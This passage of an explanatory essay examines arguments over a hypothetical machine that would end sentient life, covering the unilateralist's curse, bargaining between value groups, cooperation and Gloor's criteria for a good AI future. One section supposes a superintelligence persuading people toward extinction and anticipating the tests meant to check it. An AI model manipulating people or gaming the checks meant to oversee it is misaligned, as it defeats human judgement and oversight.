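Nobody in this model is selfish, and the groups' estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. In practice, groups that read the same books would tend to make the same mistakes. This would lower the 64 per cent somewhat, but make it more likely that several groups were wrong at the same time.

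As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. One way to follow it is to share evidence and arguments until people agree. Another is for each agent to ask what the act would be worth if everyone else who had considered it had decided against it. In one version of their model, where the typical error is 1, two agents should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and four agents only if they estimate it at more than 1. Agents can also follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" by keeping their own opinions and letting a group decide, for example by majority vote.

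Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should get a vote, and that choice could decide whether the machine is used. A vote among the groups that had built one would lean towards using it, since groups that thought it a terrible idea would never have built one, but a vote among everyone affected would almost certainly go the other way. An advocate may object that animals and the future victims of torture couldn't vote, but neither could the future people who would have been glad to live. An advocate who votes on behalf of those who are absent is also relying again on the private estimate that the vote is supposed to check.

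The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often done great good, and names Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among others. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that the historical record is awkward for their argument. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism helped.

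*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a more useful answer by identifying where the curse does most damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the problem. The curse matters most where society has no such protection, and Armstrong names three cases: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. He thinks future AI belongs to all three. After a machine ended sentient life, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whereas many people could have corrected Ellsberg's.

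A harder problem, raised by a commenter on the blog post, is that the model assumes everyone wants the same common good and disagrees only about whether an act would serve it. Most people who reject extinction have different values from its advocates, so an advocate can say that the formula doesn't apply. That answers the disagreement about values, but advocates also have to estimate facts, such as the chance that the machine misfires. If 20 groups of negative utilitarians each estimated that chance, the group with the lowest figure would act first, and it would probably be too optimistic even by the standards of the other 19.

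### What other people would give up cheaply

When people really want different things, they can bargain. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to remove most of the suffering in them. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

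But the ecologists care most about the variety of species and large, majestic animals, and much less about the number of termites. The two sides could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60.

A weaker group can also gain from bargaining. Suppose the ecologists can get a score of 100 − A²/100 when the welfarists get A, so the ecologists lose very little from their first concessions. Tomasik applies a standard bargaining rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning, they get about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80. By the same formula, a group with a 1 per cent chance would get about 6 instead of 1. Suffering reducers are a small minority,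 so they may have more to gain from bargaining, relative to their power, than almost anyone else.

All this depends on asking others for things they don't mind giving up. Tomasik's other example is a robotics company that trains its machines with an effective but painful algorithm. The two sides avoid a fight over a total ban by agreeing that the company can use the algorithm only when it shows an ethics committee a clear need. That prevents most of the suffering, and the company gives up little. Extinction is the opposite kind of request, because most people would lose everything they care about. An advocate couldn't easily buy their agreement either. Tomasik cites Philip Tetlock's research on sacred values, which suggests that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred makes them less willing to compromise.

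Space settlement looks more promising. CLR suggests that suffering reducers accept other people's ambition to settle space, provided those people work harder to reduce the suffering this would involve. They would focus more on making settlement humane and well governed, and less on making it more likely.

Real bargains are harder than this because each side has to check that the other keeps its word, which may be impossible once settlers are thousands of light-years apart. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to make a deal is before anyone leaves. Nobody knows how large the gains would be. CLR's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* tries to estimate them but describes its inputs as noisy and arbitrary.

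### Making enemies

Refusing to bargain may turn out worse for altruists than getting nothing. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that the most worrying s-risks probably involve agents who cause suffering deliberately, and that most of these would arise from conflict or hatred. Altruists who provoke people needlessly could make what they care about a target for revenge, because anyone who wanted to hurt a group devoted to preventing suffering would know to threaten to cause it.

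Vinding also points out how much people already agree on. Everyone can accept that the worst s-risks are worth avoiding, and most people would prevent intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing to do it. A hostile movement loses that support.

The May 2025 attack on a Palm Springs fertility clinic, which the FBI linked to antinatalist beliefs, is an extreme case. Most antinatalists reject violence, but one man's attack could still lead people who had never heard of antinatalism to associate it with terrorism.

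Years earlier, Reducing Suffering had urged antinatalists to avoid angry messages and to lobby for things they could achieve, such as research into the humane slaughter of fish. It argued that pushing for the elimination of humanity "in a world full of people who love life" would not work.

Cooperation has limits too. Vinding doesn't think people should stop defending victims of extreme suffering to be agreeable, and he accepts that fear of confrontation can make people too accommodating.

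### If nobody could retaliate

Most of these reasons for cooperating are strategic, so they might lapse for someone with overwhelming power. CLR illustrates the strategic case with two clubs at a university fair, each promoting a text editor that the other considers harmful. They can help to organise the fair or work only on their own booths:

| | The other club helps | The other club doesn't |
|---|---|---|
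| **We help** | 10 for us, 10 for them | −2.5 for us, 20 for them |
| **We don't** | 20 for us, −2.5 for them | 7.5 for us, 7.5 for them |

Each club does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but when neither helps, each gets 7.5 instead of the 10 it would get if both helped. If the fair takes place every year, both clubs have a reason to help, because a club that refuses one year can expect the other to refuse the next. But there are no dealings after extinction, so a negative utilitarian with a machine that nobody could resist would have no future cooperation or reputation to protect. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, and that compromise is much harder to secure once one faction controls everything.

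One reply is that nobody starts out with that kind of power. Anyone who wanted to build the machine would first need money, staff, computers and a good deal of trust. If they intended to cooperate only until they could win, everyone else would have a reason to stop them early. CLR advises against secretly cheating people with other values, because deception tends to be discovered and one slip can ruin a reputation. It recommends becoming someone who actually wants to help. That is good advice for nearly everybody, but it does not deal with a skilled and patient liar, or with someone who comes into such power unexpectedly.

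In a section he contributed to the CLR essay, Caspar Oesterheld gives a reason to respect other people's values that doesn't depend on fear of retaliation. The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but have different values. If we decide to respect their values when we have the power to ignore them, it becomes more likely that they are deciding the same about ours. This reason could apply even to someone whose AGI no one could resist. But it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on the existence of agents we will never meet, and Oesterheld thinks it is unclear whether the idea has strong implications for how we should treat other humans.

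The reasons based on error also still apply, because power doesn't make Anna's moral theory true or her estimate of the risk of a misfire accurate. But if she were certain of negative utilitarianism and certain that the machine would work, none of the arguments about cooperation would stop her, except perhaps Oesterheld's. The objection is correct on this point, which gives everyone else a good reason not to depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the most power.

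Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a separate reason for spreading power widely. Many people care a little about ending factory farming or distant poverty, but each would rather spend their own money on themselves. If they all agreed to contribute, they could all be better off by their own standards. Forethought tentatively concludes that a future with many people holding some power would offer more opportunities for such agreements.

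### A future most people could support

In his reply to Metzinger, Gloor describes what an altruistic vision for a future with advanced AI should look like if reducing suffering is extremely important. He gives three criteria:

1. As many people as possible support it.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
3. Any plan for carrying it out has safeguards against catastrophic failure.

Gloor thinks the first criterion most probably rules out universal antinatalism. The machine could fully meet the second but has serious difficulty meeting the third, since nobody would be left to repair a failure. Metzinger's Scenario 2, in which the superintelligence helps people change how their brains work, could meet the first two criteria if its details appealed to people with many different values.

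Gloor uses the word "comparatively" deliberately, because he wants people to compare a proposed future with the other likely ones, some of which contain astronomical suffering. Some people's idea of a good future includes rock climbing, with its sore muscles and moments of fear, and he thinks it would be extremely uncooperative for suffering reducers to object. He compares complaining about traces of suffering in a utopia to a spoiled child who survives a crash, is given a new car the next day, and complains about the colour. He also suspects that near-perfect outcomes may be very unlikely, and that suffering reducers may gain most from the third criterion.

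A negative utilitarian might answer that broad support is a poor guide, since most people also support farming practices that cause enormous suffering. Gloor's second criterion is meant to exclude futures that are popular but cruel, but he doesn't say what to do when it conflicts with broad support. If the only future with broad support contained billions of miserable animals, suffering reducers would have to decide how much weight to give popularity. The third criterion is easier to agree on, because people with almost any values want to avoid a plan whose small mistakes leave the world worse than if nobody had tried.

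### Could the machine talk people into it?

If the machine could win people over, extinction might meet Gloor's first criterion after all. But in Metzinger's thought experiment, people reject the machine's conclusion and go to war with it. A war would be a bad result even for someone who agreed with the machine, because it is the kind of conflict that Vinding thinks could lead to the worst suffering.

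Gloor's test of persuasion without trickery depends on what counts as trickery. Tomasik considers evidence, logic and clear thought experiments legitimate ways to change someone's mind, and deceptive images, ominous music and smears underhanded. But he adds that what counts as legitimate depends on the listener. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to become a killer. A mother might likewise refuse to hear an argument that would lead her to agree to her children's deaths. Her refusal would protect something she values, and it needn't be a sign of bias.

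People could test whether the machine was persuading them with good reasons. They could ask it to argue for extinction to one group and against extinction to another. If it convinced both groups, that would show only that it was persuasive. They could also have people who understood the argument explain it to others with the machine switched off, and then wait several years to see who still agreed. An argument that passed these tests would deserve serious attention, though the machine might have predicted the tests and chosen an argument that would pass them.

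Even honest persuasion would probably leave some people unconvinced. Reducing Suffering argues that if 99 per cent of people accepted ordinary antinatalism, the other 1 per cent would go on having children and pass on their outlook. In a population of eight billion, that is 80 million people. The machine would have to either let them live, so that sentient life continued, or override them and act without their consent. Infants and animals couldn't consent at all. So persuasion might legitimise a voluntary decline in the human population, but not the ending of all sentient life.

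### Ordinary choices that bear on extinction

Someone can think extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence without wanting to bring it about by force. In a paper still in progress, Knutsson (2022) asks what such a person may do. He also considers people who think only that some things matter more than preventing extinction, and people with no firm opinion. He looks only at what he calls moderate acts, leaving out killing, forced sterilisation, infiltration and sabotage.

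Most of his examples concern priorities. A civil servant might argue that a government should spend less on settling space and more on preventing the gruesome violence happening now. A scientist might support a biotechnology that could relieve much illness but carries some risk of ending humanity. Views on extinction can also affect foreign policy. Someone determined to preserve future generations might hesitate to help an invaded country in case the war escalated, while someone who counted only the harm to people now alive might be more willing to help.

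Knutsson argues that publishing, advising and working in government are generally permissible, and that holding these views on extinction does not make such activities wrong. He claims only that dubious practices, such as some kinds of lobbying, are permissible for people with these views if they are permissible for others.

He answers the charge of extremism by saying that writing a book or taking part in a normal decision isn't an extreme method, and that a view doesn't become extremist because few people share it. He also rejects the charge that people with these views would be infiltrating institutions, since they needn't hide or misrepresent anything. He thinks one of them could even hold a job monitoring asteroids, as long as they did it properly, and could say that the job pays the bills.

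His argument works best for acts that leave the decision to other people. If a civil servant argues openly for a smaller space budget, ministers and voters can refuse, so one person's misjudgement does limited damage. Some roles on his list lack this check. A scientist who could release a risky organism without anyone else's approval would be in the same position as Thomas Austin when he released his rabbits, and the decision would not be moderate just because research is a normal job.
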